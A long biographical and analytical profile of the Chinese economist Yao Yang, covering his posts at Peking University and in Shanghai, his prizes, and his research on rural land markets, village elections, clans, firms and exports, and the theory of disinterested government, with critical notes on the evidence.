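# Yao Yang, Chinese development economist: career, research and public positions

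## Career from Peking University to Shanghai

Yao Yang (姚洋, or "Yang Yao" in his English-language papers) is a Chinese development economist, born in Xi'an in 1964. He spent most of his career at Peking University, where he ran a research centre and later also the school that grew out of it. Since July 2025 he has headed a finance institute in Shanghai. He has published more than a hundred papers, mostly on China, in journals including the *American Economic Review* and the *American Political Science Review*. He explains China's growth with the idea of a "disinterested government", one that allocates resources without regard to the political power of social groups.

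General readers are more likely to know his commentary. He has written for the *Financial Times*, *Foreign Affairs* and Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion columns to newspapers worldwide. One of his Project Syndicate columns, "China Should Import Inflation" (July 2011), ran in 26 publications in seven languages, according to *Yang Yao*, a profile on the website of BiMBA, Peking University's international business school.

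### From geography to economics

The fullest record of Yao's education and posts is the National School of Development's *简历* (CV), dated August 2025. He took his first degree, in economic geography, at Peking University in 1986, with a thesis on the geographical causes of iodine-deficiency disease in southern Ningxia, in north-west China. He then moved to the university's management science centre for a master's degree in development economics, supervised by Justin Yifu Lin, later chief economist of the World Bank. His master's thesis, finished in 1989, was on surplus labour in Chinese agriculture, meaning workers who could leave the farms without reducing output.

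From August 1989 to August 1991, Yao worked at a transformer factory in Xi'an that was part of a state manufacturer of electrical equipment. BiMBA lists his job there as management assistant. He then went to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he completed his PhD in the Department of Agricultural and Applied Economics in 1996 under Michael R. Carter. His dissertation consists of three essays on the effects of poorly functioning markets and institutions in rural China. He and Carter later wrote together about land rights, and for some years after the doctorate Yao's papers focused on rural issues such as the rights to use and rent out land and migration from villages for work.

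### CCER and the school that grew out of it

Yao joined the China Center for Economic Research (CCER) at Peking University as a lecturer in January 1997. Lin and five other economists trained abroad had founded the centre in 1994 (National School of Development, *About Us*). In *Building Up A Market-oriented Research and Education Institution in A Transitional Economy*, Lin (2005) wrote that they founded it because the spread of markets had increased the need for people who could teach and use modern economics. China had no modern economics profession when it began to leave central planning, and modern economics had contributed little to the transition. The Ford Foundation and the World Bank supported the centre at the start. The Ford Foundation also gave Yao a "returning scholarship" of $25,000 for 1997–98, according to his English profile at the National School of Development, *YAO Yang*.

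In 1996, the China Center for Economic Research (CCER) had started its master's and doctoral teaching and opened a programme that let Peking University undergraduates take economics as a second degree. The National School of Development counts Yao among the well-known professors who came after the six founders, along with Zhou Qiren, Lu Feng and Song Guoqing. He rose quickly, becoming associate professor in July 1999, full professor in August 2002 and deputy director in November 2003. In 2004 the Ministry of Education chose CCER as one of its hundred key institutes in the humanities and social sciences, according to the centre's *About Us*.

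The centre was young, and its staff had to teach whatever courses were needed. Yao taught advanced microeconomics to graduate students in 1997, and in the autumn of 1998 he taught MBA students management information systems and basic computing. From 2002 he mainly taught development economics. The later courses on his CV show his interests moving towards politics and philosophy. In 2015 he taught social justice with two colleagues, and in 2019 he began two courses, one on the "new political economy" (the use of economic methods to study political decisions) and one on economic and political philosophy. Students seem to have liked him. Peking University's student union named him a best teacher in 2006, and its graduate union named him a best supervisor in 2017.

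The National School of Development (NSD) opened on 25 October 2008 to add management and public policy to CCER's economics, and to advise government as well as teach. The National School of Development (2008) reported about forty invited guests at the opening, including a vice-minister of education and a vice-director of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency. Lin attended as chief economist of the World Bank.

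CCER continued inside the new school as its economics research centre, with its own director, journal and discussion paper series, so the description of the event on NSD's web pages as a change of name is a little too simple. Yao's titles overlap because both institutions existed at once. He became deputy dean of NSD in October 2008 while still deputy director of CCER, then director of CCER in January 2010 and dean of NSD in November 2012. He held both top posts for more than eleven years. From November 2006 to April 2011 he also chaired the management committee of the university's social science survey centre.

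### The deanship, 2012–2024

Yao succeeded Zhou Qiren as dean, as NetEase Finance noted in *2013网易经济学家年会参会嘉宾 姚洋*, his speaker biography for its annual economists' conference. The school widened its work during his term, joining a national pilot scheme for think tanks in 2015 and adding an institute for students from developing countries in 2016. The National School of Development lists both among its milestones in *The 30th Anniversary Achievement Exhibition* (2024).

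The new institute, the Institute of South-South Cooperation and Development, teaches in English and offers a master's degree in public administration and a doctorate in national development to middle-ranking and senior civil servants from developing countries. According to its recruitment notice for 2024, all its full-time professors are also professors at NSD. Yao was its executive dean from 2016 to October 2024 and taught a course there on the political economy of China's growth, a main subject for officials who had come to Beijing to learn how China developed.

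In August 2022 Yao also became dean of BiMBA, the business school within NSD, after a joint meeting of NSD's party and administrative leaders decided on 7 August that the dean of NSD would hold both posts (BiMBA, 2022). By then NSD's programmes ranged from an undergraduate economics degree to executive MBAs and a professional doctorate in management. NSD reports a total of 965 master's graduates, 138 doctoral graduates and more than 10,000 holders of the second degree in economics, but these figures go back to the founding of CCER, and most of the growth may have come before Yao was dean.

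Since 2010 Yao has coordinated the Chinese side of a US–China economic dialogue that meets each January in New York and each June in Beijing. In 2020 he edited *China 2049*, a book on the country's long-run prospects, with his colleague Huang Yiping and the American economist David Dollar; the Brookings Institution published the English edition. It is hard to judge how much Yao himself contributed to the school's expansion from the school's own list of milestones. Lin and other founders were still on the faculty, and the national think-tank scheme was not the work of a dean.

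Yao stepped down as dean of NSD in January 2024. Huang, who works on macroeconomics and digital finance, succeeded him and signed *Message from the Dean* ahead of the school's thirtieth anniversary that year. Huang now also heads the South-South institute, according to *黄益平*, his profile at the BiMBA business school. Yao remained director of CCER for a year and a half after stepping down as dean.

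### The move to Shanghai

At the end of July 2025 Yao joined Shanghai University of Finance and Economics full-time, as dean of its Di-shui-hu Advanced Finance Institute (DAFI) in Lingang, a special economic area of Shanghai. The area's administrative committee, the university and the Lingang Group founded the institute on the model of international business schools. The institute's *Two Years of Accumulation* describes an anniversary meeting in May 2025, which puts the founding in 2023.

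Yao had lectured there since 2024, and in the spring of 2025 he taught its finance master's students a course on Xi Jinping Thought. SUFE-DAFI's *Professor YAO Yang Joins SUFE on a Full-time Basis* describes at length what the institute hopes to gain from him, including research on development economics and on China's financial system, but does not give Yao's own reasons for leaving Beijing. SUFE-DAFI's *Dean YAO Yang* reports that in his first opening class as dean, he told students that the institute's location in Lingang gives researchers something new to study, because Lingang handles the cross-border payments and fundraising that Chinese companies need when they expand abroad.

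He still held the post in September 2026. On 5 September he spoke as dean at the ceremony for new students, where the institute launched a joint doctorate with the research institute of China's central bank, a master's track in finance for technology companies, and an MBA in artificial intelligence and finance. Securities Times covered the event in *深化产教融合赋能新金融*. Nine days later the financial news site Jinrongjie published his remarks on the stock market in *经济学家姚洋* (2026), which listed him as dean of DAFI and visiting professor at Peking University.

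Some online profiles of Yao are out of date. BiMBA still lists him as dean of the National School of Development (NSD), and the Robert Bosch Academy's *Yao Yang*, a page about a German fellowship he held in 2013 and 2015, lists him as both dean of NSD and director of CCER. NSD's Chinese profile, *姚洋*, gives his new post in Shanghai correctly but still lists him as chair of the China Economic Annual Conference. He left that position in December 2025, according to DAFI's *姚洋*, his faculty page in Shanghai.

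Careful sources also differ on two dates, though neither difference matters much. The CV lists July 2025 for his departure from the CCER directorship and April 2016 for his start at the South-South institute, while SUFE-DAFI gives June 2025 and January 2016. The CV is more reliable here, since NSD's English profile gives the same dates.

### The journal and other offices

Yao is the founding editor of *China Economic Quarterly* (经济学（季刊）), CCER's Chinese-language journal. He edited it from April 2001 to August 2013 and returned as editor in October 2017, a post he still held in August 2025. The first issue included his article on the pursuit of freedom, an early sign of the interest in political philosophy that later led to his books on Confucianism. CCER's original purpose was to build a modern economics profession in China, and that profession needed somewhere to publish in Chinese.

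He has done less editing for English-language journals. He was an associate editor of *Agricultural Economics* from 2007 and sat on the editorial board of *World Development* from 2010 to 2013. He has also refereed for the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy*.

Yao chaired the China Economic Annual Conference from December 2020 to December 2025 and has chaired the Contemporary Economics Foundation since 2021. He belongs to the China Economists 50 Forum, and since April 2024 he has headed the supervisory board of the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank on financial policy. He served on an expert committee of the Ministry of Agriculture from 2015 to 2018 and advised the governments of Guangxi, Shandong and Shaanxi at various times between 2017 and 2024. He also joined an OECD expert group on measuring economic performance, and the International Economic Association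 made him a fellow in December 2024. Since 2024 he has coordinated the Chinese side of a working group of Chinese and American economists.

These memberships are evidence of Yao's standing and access, but not of influence on any particular decision. The influence that comes with a seat on an advisory committee in China varies widely.

### Prizes

The prizes are more informative because most were awarded for a specific piece of work. The CV links the main ones to the following publications.

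| Prize | Work |
|---|---|
| Pu Shan Award, top prize, and Sun Yefang Award, both 2008 | Paper with Zhang Ye on the domestic technology content of China's exports (2008) |
| Zhang Peigang Award in development economics, first prize for books, 2008 | *Land, Institutions and Agricultural Development* (2004) |
| Pu Shan Award, 2010 | Paper with Wang Zetian on structural change and the Balassa–Samuelson effect (2009) |
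| Beijing municipal prize in humanities and social sciences, first prize, 2010 | *Economic Reform as Institutional Innovation* (2008) |
| Sun Yefang Award, 2014 | Paper with Zhong Ninghua on unions and workers' welfare in Chinese firms (2013) |
| Springer Nature book prize on China's development, 2023 | *China and the West: A Pragmatic Confucian's View* (2023) |

The Chinese Association of International Economics gives the Pu Shan Award for work in international economics. The second Pu Shan paper is about the Balassa–Samuelson effect, the tendency of a country's price level to rise relative to other countries' as its export industries become more productive. Yao did not receive the 2010 award until March 2011, and a similar delay may explain why some biographies date his first Sun Yefang Award to 2009.

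Yao's two Sun Yefang Awards, two Pu Shan Awards and Zhang Peigang Award were for work on trade, labour or land. His 2009 article on the theory of disinterested government received a more modest honour when the Chinese journal *Economic Review* included it among the outstanding papers of its first thirty years.

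## Research on land, village elections, firms and exports

Much of Yao's empirical research grew out of his dissertation on rural China. He studied farmland first and then the committees that govern villages. He has also worked on firms and exports.

### Who farms the land

Village collectives own China's farmland. Households hold the right to use their plots and keep what they earn from them, but they cannot sell the land. Many villages also take land back from time to time and redistribute it as families grow and shrink. This keeps holdings fairly equal, but a farmer may lose a field he has spent years improving.

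Using a 2003 farm survey, Che (2012) found in *Mismatch* that full land reallocations tend to follow an egalitarian rule, while partial ones take some account of each household's productivity, so village leaders do sometimes consider efficiency.

Renting can correct a poor allocation of land. Suppose two families each hold four mu (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare). One family has four adults at home, and the other has one because the rest work in a factory. An extra mu is worth more to the first family, so both gain if it rents land from the second. In *The Development of the Land Lease Market in Rural China* (2000), Yao studied what makes such a market develop. He built a theoretical model and tested it with data from three counties in the coastal province of Zhejiang, covering two periods between 1988 and 1993. He found more leasing where farmers differed more in productivity and where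 the labour market was freer. The second result makes sense because a family has little reason to rent out its land if its members have no other work. But three counties in one province are a narrow base for conclusions about rural China, and the causation could partly run the other way if being able to rent out land helps people take other jobs.

Carter and Yao (1999), in *Specialization without regret*, argued that the right to transfer land matters as well as security, particularly where industry is spreading. Debates about property rights often focus on security, meaning whether a farmer can count on keeping his land. A farmer who may soon leave for a factory job will hesitate to invest in his soil, but he has less to regret if he can rent out the improved field at a higher price. From repeated surveys of farm households, Carter and Yao concluded that combining strong transfer rights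 with incomplete security may have much to recommend it. This compromise was useful for China because villages could keep reallocating land while families gained more freedom to rent it.

Their next study estimated how freer renting would affect efficiency. If a family can easily hire workers and rent land, the way it farms should not depend on how many people live in the house. Economists call this "separability", and they commonly test for it across all households at once. In *Local versus Global Separability in Agricultural Household Models*, Carter and Yao (2002) argued that a broken market may constrain only some families. They allowed for different groups of households and estimated the model by simulated maximum likelihood, which uses random draws to approximate probabilities that are too complex to calculate exactly. Using Chinese data, they rejected the all-at-once test. They also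 predicted that freer transfer rights would make the value of an extra unit of land or labour more equal across families, as efficiency requires. This prediction depends on the accuracy of their model of household behaviour.

Later evidence supports this. In *Land Rental Markets in the Process of Rural Structural Transformation*, Deininger and Jin found gains from land rental in China, but also transaction costs that kept many producers out of the market.

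The same rules affect migration. A family whose members move to the city may lose land at the next reallocation, and if it cannot rent out its plots, it earns nothing from them while the workers are away. Yao's CV lists a 2002 article with Li Jing on egalitarian land distribution and labour migration.

### Elections and inequality within villages

A village committee has three to seven members, led by a chairman. Higher officials usually appointed the members until a trial law of 1987 called for elections, which then spread in stages. A permanent law in 1998 gave villagers the right to nominate candidates. The village's Communist Party secretary was still appointed, and by law the committee works under the Party's leadership, so it was unclear whether the elections mattered.

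In an early study of village elections, *Grassroots Democracy and Local Governance* (2006), Wang and Yao used data from 48 villages between 1986 and 2002. They found that elections raised the share of village budgets spent on public services and investment, and cut the shares spent on administration and handed over to the township government.

Shen and Yao (2006), in *Grassroots Democracy and Income Distribution*, studied whether elections had limited income inequality in the same number of villages, in eight provinces. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The average village coefficient rose from 0.26 in 1987 to 0.32 in 2001.

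A simple comparison could mislead, because villages with sharp internal conflicts might both hold elections early and be more unequal. Shen and Yao therefore used instruments, meaning factors that affect when a village votes but should not otherwise affect its inequality. Their instruments were whether the province had adopted the election law, the number of surnames in the village and the share of people with the most common surname. They reasoned that a village with many surnames has more competing interests and so more demand for elections. Their preferred model also accounted for the effect of the previous year's inequality on the current year's.

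In this model, a first election reduced the Gini coefficient by 0.033, or 11.8% of the average. The abstract of a later version, *Does Grassroots Democracy Reduce Income Distribution in China* (2009), gives the reduction as 0.04, or 14.3%. Shen and Yao found that transfers to households became no more generous or favourable to the poor, while public spending rose by 189 to 237 yuan per person (271 yuan in the later version). They concluded that roads, schools and similar projects had reduced inequality, although they inferred the rise in investment from total spending and transfers because the survey did not record investment directly.

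The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on the instruments. The preferred model shows no effect of elections on inequality without them, and the result with them is credible only if surnames affect inequality solely through elections, which Yao's later work on family clans makes doubtful. Shen and Yao also report that their test of the instruments returned a p-value of 1 in every version of the model. This is weak reassurance, because the test often gives that result when a model has too many instruments for the size of the sample, and 48 villages is a small sample. They also filled in three missing survey years with averages of the years on either side.

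A larger dataset gives some support. *Elections in China* (2012), by Martinez-Bravo, Padro i Miquel and colleagues including Yao, covered more than two hundred villages and found a "moderate decline in income inequality" after elections began.

### Clans and public investment

Xu and Yao (2014), in *Informal Institutions, Collective Action, and Public Investment in Rural China*, asked whether clans, which are groups of families descended from a common male ancestor, help villages pay for public works. Village committees had little power to force people to contribute, so a new road or irrigation ditch depended on persuading poor households to pay.

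They used records from 220 villages between 1986 and 2005 to compare each village's investment under elected chairmen from its two largest clans with its investment under other chairmen. Comparing a village with itself controls for its permanent features, such as terrain. Investment was more than 35% higher on average under chairmen from the large clans, and the difference was greater where those clans had kept up a lineage hall, a sign that they were well organised.

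This has two plausible explanations. Clan members might help their chairman collect money, or they might watch him more closely and stop him from wasting it. Xu and Yao found that villagers at almost all income levels paid more in levies under large-clan chairmen. Administrative costs, where officials can hide their own consumption, were no lower. Large clans therefore seem to have helped chairmen raise money, but there is little sign that they stopped them from wasting it.

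Voters may choose a large-clan candidate when they already want a new school, which would make the clan appear responsible for a school the village would have built anyway. As a check, Xu and Yao looked at close elections, where chance largely decides whether the large-clan candidate wins. Jinwen Wu, who later replicated the study under Xu's supervision, advises caution about this check too, because the winners and losers of close elections can differ in more than their clan.

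Wu's replication broadly confirms the main result. A newer statistical method gives an estimate of 0.39 on a logarithmic scale, close to the original figures of 0.41 for the largest clan and 0.30 for the second-largest, though the range of uncertainty runs from 0.03 to 0.75. Villages had an investment project in only about a fifth of the years, so an average increase of 35% could mean more frequent projects, larger ones or both, and I would not read it as a precise percentage. Wu also says it is unresolved whether large clans come to dominate village politics and keep the benefits for themselves.

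### Why an autocracy introduced elections and then weakened them

The most ambitious of these studies is *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (2022), which Yao wrote with Monica Martinez-Bravo, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Nancy Qian. They wanted to know why a one-party state would let villagers elect their leaders, and why it later took away much of those leaders' power.

Their explanation starts with the difficulty any large organisation has in supervising its staff. A government needs local officials to carry out its policies, but they may prefer to do little or to enrich themselves. In the 1980s China had about 700,000 village governments, and the central government could not tell which were doing their jobs. Peng Zhen, a leader of the national legislature, said in 1987 that the state could not supervise rural officials, "not even if we had 48 hours a day".

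The government could build a bureaucracy to monitor villages, but that takes money and years of work. Elections require less of both because villagers already know whether the ditch has been dug and who has been pocketing the rent on village land, and they can vote a bad chairman out. But a chairman who needs votes has little reason to enforce orders that villagers hate. So elections appeal to an autocrat whose bureaucracy is weak. Once the state can supervise villages more closely, it can have both popular and unpopular policies carried out, and it has less use for elected leaders with real power.

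To test this, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues built a dataset from the administrative records of 217 villages for 1986–2005, so they did not have to rely on people's memories. They took advantage of the fact that villages began voting in different years. Imagine that one village first votes in 1988 and another in the same province in 1992. If spending on public works rises by 50,000 yuan in the first village between 1987 and 1990, and by 20,000 in the second, the method credits the election with the difference of 30,000. In full, the model is:

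outcome = β × election + village effect + year effect + province trend + error

Here "election" is 0 before a village's first vote and 1 from that year on, and β is the effect of introducing elections. The village effect accounts for permanent differences between villages, the year effect for national changes, and the province trend for differences in how fast provinces develop.

This comparison works only if the two villages would otherwise have changed in the same way. Provinces imposed the elections, and villages could not choose the date. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues checked sixteen village characteristics, including income, inequality and earlier public spending, and none predicted when a village in a given province would first vote. For the outcomes they could track year by year, they saw no change before the first election.

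| Outcome, per village and year | Effect of introducing elections | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Public works paid for by villagers | +166,040 yuan | 94,600 yuan |
| Village land leased to enterprises | −61.6 mu | 111 mu |
| Exemptions from the one-child policy | +0.097 | 0.55 |
| Chance of land expropriation by higher government | −1.3 percentage points | 2% |
| Special aid from higher government | −6,660 yuan | 14,900 yuan |
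| Public works paid for by higher government | −8,070 yuan | 42,800 yuan |

Villagers wanted public works and resented land leases to enterprises, which leaders could easily exploit for private gain. They also hated the one-child policy and expropriation, and the state wanted village leaders to help enforce both. All four results are in the direction the theory predicts. The effects on public works and exemptions are statistically significant at the 5% level, while the two land results narrowly miss significance at the 10% level.

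The last two rows check whether higher governments had simply started to favour villages that held elections. If they had, their payments to those villages should also have risen, but the estimates show no such rise. I find this check weaker than it looks because the estimates are imprecise and compatible with an increase in public works funding from higher governments of more than 60% of the average. The effect on villagers' own spending is also uncertain, with a 95% range from about 3,000 to 329,000 yuan.

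The size of the effects is also uncertain because nearly every village held elections by the late 1990s. For later years, the method has few villages without elections to use as a comparison, so it relies partly on villages that had been voting for years. This can distort the estimate if the effects of elections change over time.

Other evidence indicates that the elections had real effects. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues examined who signed off four kinds of village decision, such as public investment and the reallocation of land. After elections began, the number of these decisions signed off by the chairman alone rose by an average of 0.24, while the number signed off by the Party secretary alone fell by 0.19. Chairmen who granted more exemptions from the one-child policy were more likely to win re-election. In a separate household survey, people who were 18 to 25 when their county first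 held village elections rated their trust in local officials 0.6 points higher on a 0–10 scale than people who had been older. But that survey overlapped with the village data in only twelve counties.

The second half of the study covers the loss of village autonomy. From 2003, a national tax reform barred villages from charging fees for public investment and made them depend on money from higher levels of government. Many county governments then took control of village accounts, sent officials to spend a day or two a week in a village, or placed university graduates there. If the theory is right, counties with more revenue should tighten control more, but less so in remote villages, which are harder to supervise.

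The authors tested this on 101 of the villages from 2002 to 2017, measuring a county's capacity by its revenue as a share of its economy. In villages close to the county seat, a rise of one standard deviation in this share was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the number of decisions the chairman signed alone. The fall was about a third smaller in villages one standard deviation further away. Most of those decisions now needed the Party secretary's signature as well. Richer counties were also more likely to take control of village accounts, but the results for resident officials were weaker, and those for graduates were not statistically significant.

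This part of the study is less certain than the first because revenue was not randomly assigned to counties, and county governments that collect more tax may differ in other ways that make them more controlling. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues tested several rival explanations, including the career ambitions of county Party secretaries and the economic importance of nearby villages, and their results held up. They accept that changes in national priorities may also have mattered, and say that bureaucratic capacity made tighter control possible but was not its only cause.

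The claim about why Beijing introduced village elections is the hardest to establish, because comparing villages can show only what the elections did. The paper's own account of the 1980s policy debate complicates its theory a little, since neither side saw the whole trade-off that the theory describes. Supporters of elections did not accept that the state would lose control, and opponents did not foresee better public services. The leaders may have made a good trade-off by accident and understood only later what they had given up.

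The study is still a serious challenge to the hope that village elections were a first step towards national democracy. In its account, elections help an autocracy through a period of weakness, and economic growth then pays for tighter control. The study describes a similar pattern in Indonesia under Suharto, whose government cut village leaders' powers after oil revenues rose. China's village elections continue, though the winners have less power, so "abandon" is too strong a word in the title of the summary by Stanford's China economics centre (SCCEI), *Why Did China Experiment with and then Abandon Village Elections?*

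### Firms, workers and exports

Yao's work on firms raises similar problems of comparison. He and Zhong Ninghua asked whether unions improve workers' welfare, using evidence from twelve cities. According to Yao's CV, the Chinese article appeared in 2008 and the English one, in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, in 2013. Chinese unions belong to a single official federation under the Communist Party and might do little bargaining, so their effect is not obvious. It is also hard to measure. If large, profitable firms are more likely to have unions, workers at unionized firms may be better paid for reasons unrelated to the union.

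The effects of privatisation are hard to measure for a related reason. Huang Lingwen and Yao studied its effect on employment in eleven cities, in articles published in Chinese in 2007 and in English in 2010. State firms often employed more people than they needed, so a privatised firm that cut jobs might have cut them anyway. Estimating what the firm would have done under state ownership is difficult because governments did not pick firms for sale at random. Yao and Guo Kai had already tested five hypotheses about why China privatised its state firms.

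In his research on trade, Yao studied how much of the technology in China's exports was Chinese. A country can export more advanced goods without making more advanced things itself. Suppose a factory exports toys with a technology score of 10, of which Chinese parts and work contribute 8. It then switches to tablets with a score of 50, but imported chips and screens account for 45. Judged by the finished goods, the technology in its exports has risen fivefold, but the domestic part has fallen from 8 to 5.

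In 2008, Yao and Zhang Ye studied changes in this domestic content nationally and in two coastal provinces, Jiangsu and Guangdong. The provincial comparison is useful because places that assemble imported parts can differ greatly from places that make their own, and a national average may not show this. Any such measure is difficult because it depends on knowing where the parts came from. Factories that assemble goods for export often use far more imported parts than factories in the same industry that sell within China, so an industry-wide average can overstate the domestic content of exports.

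## Why China grew: the theory of disinterested government

After 1978 China followed much of the advice economists give poor countries. It kept its budget roughly in balance, opened up to trade and foreign investment, freed most prices and sold most of its state firms. Other governments received the same advice, often from donors who made it a condition of aid, but did not follow it. In *The Disinterested Government*, a paper for the United Nations University's development research institute, Yao (2009) asked why China's government chose differently. Only thirteen economies had grown by at least 7% a year for 25 years or more since the Second World War. Yao doubted that the rest had failed out of ignorance, since anyone with basic training in economics can understand the policies, so he looked for a political explanation.

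### What "disinterested" means

Yao's answer is that China's government had no favourites. In the 2009 paper, a disinterested government forms no alliance with any section of society and gives none of them special treatment. He and Yao (2013), in *Equality, the Disinterested Government and Economic Growth*, gave a more exact definition. If k is a group's wealth, v its political power and g what the government provides to it, then v makes no difference to g for any two groups i and j:

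gᵢ(kᵢ, kⱼ, vᵢ, vⱼ) = gᵢ(kᵢ, kⱼ)

The 2013 definition allows unequal treatment. China gave its special economic zones privileges that the rest of the country lacked. That seems to conflict with the 2009 definition, but it fits the 2013 one if Beijing chose the zones for what they could produce.

A disinterested government can tax people heavily for its own benefit, as long as it does not care whom it takes from. Yao called this "identity-blind" predation in *The End of the Beijing Consensus* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2010). Such a government need not be democratic, and an elected government is not disinterested if it favours its own voters, as Yao thinks populist governments do. Strength is not enough either, since China's state was more authoritarian before 1978, when its growth was unimpressive, and Latin America's right-wing military regimes used their power to protect elites.

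He and Yao also distinguish their idea from the "developmental state", the usual term for East Asian governments that made growth their top priority. A disinterested government may not aim for growth, which can be a by-product of pursuing its own interests. Yao's example is medieval Genoa, whose feuding clans hired an outsider with his own soldiers to run the city. The outsider came for the money, but he had little reason to take sides because he had no ties to any clan.

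### How equality restrains a ruler

The He and Yao model has a ruler and two social groups. In each period the ruler announces a tax rate and a level of public services for each group, and the groups accept or reject the plan. If both accept, the plan goes ahead. If both reject it, each group produces what it can from its own wealth, without public services. If only one accepts, that group can side with the ruler and fight the other. The winner takes the loser's wealth, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of all political power.

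Suppose each group has wealth of 100, so the winner of a fight would have 200. If they are equally powerful, a fight is worth 100 on average to each, no more than they already have, so people who dislike risk will keep the peace. Now suppose one group has 70% of the power. A fight is worth 140 to that group but only 60 to the other, so the weaker group will put up with much worse treatment.

Unequal wealth can also lead to conflict. If the groups are equally powerful but one has 180 and the other 20, the poorer group has an even chance of winning all 200 and risks only 20.

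The effect on output depends on how people produce. In the model they need both private wealth and public services, and a simple version of the production formula is:

output = (√wealth left after tax + √public services)²

A group with 100 and no services produces 100. A benevolent ruler would take 50 in tax and return all of it as services, raising output to 200. A self-interested ruler can take 75, return 25 and keep 50. The group then produces 100, as much as it could alone, so it has no reason to reject the plan. If a weaker group will settle for an output of 60, the ruler can take 85, return 15 and keep 70.

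| | Benevolent ruler | Disinterested ruler | Biased ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the stronger group | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Output of the weaker group | 200 | 100 | 60 |
| Total output | 400 | 200 | 160 |
| Kept by the ruler | 0 | 100 | 120 |

(With a disinterested ruler the two groups are equally strong.)

He and Yao prove in general that, among self-interested rulers, a disinterested one produces the highest output. Such a ruler also produces the highest growth, because families pass on a fixed share of their income to their children as capital.

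In the example, the ruler would earn more by being biased, and is disinterested only because neither group is weak enough to exploit. The stronger group would gain nothing from the bias. It would like to fight, but if it rejected the ruler's plan, the weaker group would too, and each would have only what it could produce alone. When they describe the theory in words, He and Yao say that equality frees a ruler from having to buy off powerful groups, but in their equations it mainly protects the weak from the ruler.

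The model also requires less equality than the paper's title suggests. Peace depends on each group's power being in proportion to its wealth. If one group has 90% of both, a fight is worth 180 to it and 20 to the other group, which is what they already have, and the ruler can still be disinterested. He and Yao acknowledge this rule of proportion, and they call the range of combinations that work "the equality cone". A very unequal society could therefore have a disinterested government, provided its rich were powerful and its poor were weak.

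Some of the assumptions are strong, notably that each group acts as one and that the ruler has no army. According to He and Yao, adding an army would intensify the competition between the groups without changing its basic structure. That is hard to accept for China, where the Party commands the army, which could decide the outcome of any revolt.

In the model, a disinterested government can also undermine itself. If one group is more productive, equal treatment lets it grow richer until the other has good reason to rebel, and the ruler then has to favour the poorer group. The government alternates between neutrality and bias if the productivity gap is small, and becomes permanently biased if it is large. He and Yao conclude that keeping a government disinterested requires raising the poorer group's productivity.

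### China, Taiwan and South Korea

He and Yao trace China's equality to the revolution of 1949. The Communists broke up the landed class, often brutally, and later nationalised private business. By 1978 the Gini coefficient of income was only 0.28.

Privatisation is their best evidence that the government was disinterested. From 1995 the government kept 500 to 1,000 large state firms and gave up smaller ones. Between 1995 and 2004 nearly 50 million workers in state firms lost their jobs, although Huang Lingwen and Yao had found that privatised firms cut jobs more slowly. These workers were the Party's traditional base, and many protested. The Party continued privatising quietly while it tried to find them new work. A government that put its supporters first would probably have stopped, but the government might also have continued because it could no longer afford its loss-making firms.

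The end of dual-track pricing is another example. From 1984, state firms had to sell a planned quota at below-market prices but could sell anything beyond it at market prices. Officials who controlled quotas could get rich by reselling them, and economists such as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny thought that these insiders would block further reform. The Party nevertheless abolished the system by 1994. But the insiders had profited for up to ten years by then, so they must have had some influence over policy.

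The treatment of migrant workers fits the theory less well. Cities had long denied them basic protections, and from 2003 the government dropped most of the discriminatory rules. He and Yao present this as correcting a mismatch between what migrants contributed and what they received. But they also write that protests and petitions forced the change by threatening the Party's legitimacy. That makes the change a response to a group's power to cause trouble, which is not disinterested by their own definition.

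Taiwan offers a useful comparison because the same ruler governed two different societies. On the mainland, Chiang Kai-shek depended on landlords, industrialists and warlords. His government capped farm rents at 37.5% of output, but a national survey found that most tenants still paid more than half. On Taiwan, where Japanese colonial rule had held back landlords and industrialists, he ordered land reform before he moved there in 1949. As He and Yao note, though, Chiang and his followers were also outsiders with no social ties to the Taiwanese. Like the soldier in Genoa, he may have been free to act because he was an outsider, so the comparison cannot show whether this or the weakness of landlords and industrialists made reform possible.

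South Korea had a colonial history similar to Taiwan's. Both economies stayed fairly equal as they grew, which He and Yao attribute partly to education, since nearly every child was in primary school by the 1960s. In China, by contrast, the official Gini coefficient rose to 0.48. Yet they report that China's secondary and university enrolment had caught up with South Korean and Taiwanese rates at a similar level of income, so enrolment may not explain much of the gap in inequality.

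All three cases are successes. A stronger test would include equal societies that stagnated and unequal ones that grew.

### Is there a China model?

Yao's CV lists a 2008 essay with this question as its title. In later articles, he rejected the usual descriptions of such a model and argued that China had mostly done what standard economics recommends.

The term "Washington Consensus" comes from a list of ten policies that the economist John Williamson drew up while writing about Latin America. In a 2011 speech, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke called the list "a useful starting point" for discussing growth. Yao compares China with most of the list and finds one clear exception, the government's control of interest rates. China's trade exceeded 60% of its GDP after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. By 2005, 76.7% of the state industrial firms that existed in 1995 had been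 privatized or gone bankrupt.

Property rights are the weakest part of this comparison. Yao says only that protection was improving, yet China had been growing fast for decades. In *China's Disinterested Government and the Rule of Law*, Mazur and Ursu (2017) use his theory to explain this. They argue that a disinterested government provides many of the benefits that the rule of law has for economic growth. This is plausible because an investor may worry less about weak courts if officials have no reason to single out his firm. But a neutral government can still take his land, and he has little protection if it changes its mind. Mazur and Ursu also describe disinterested government as a focus on national development, which is closer to the developmental state, a concept that He and Yao treat as distinct.

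Others think that China succeeded because it ignored Washington's advice. Ping Chen, who was Yao's colleague at CCER, credits local experiments and dual-track reform with combining rapid growth and social stability in *China Approach in a Changing World* (2009). Yao says that people who argue this way confuse the path of reform with its aim, which was a market economy. He has a fair point about where China was heading, but the path may have mattered just as much. The dual-track system let rural enterprises buy materials and sell their goods while state firms still had their quotas, and Yao himself thinks this helped the rural enterprises prosper.

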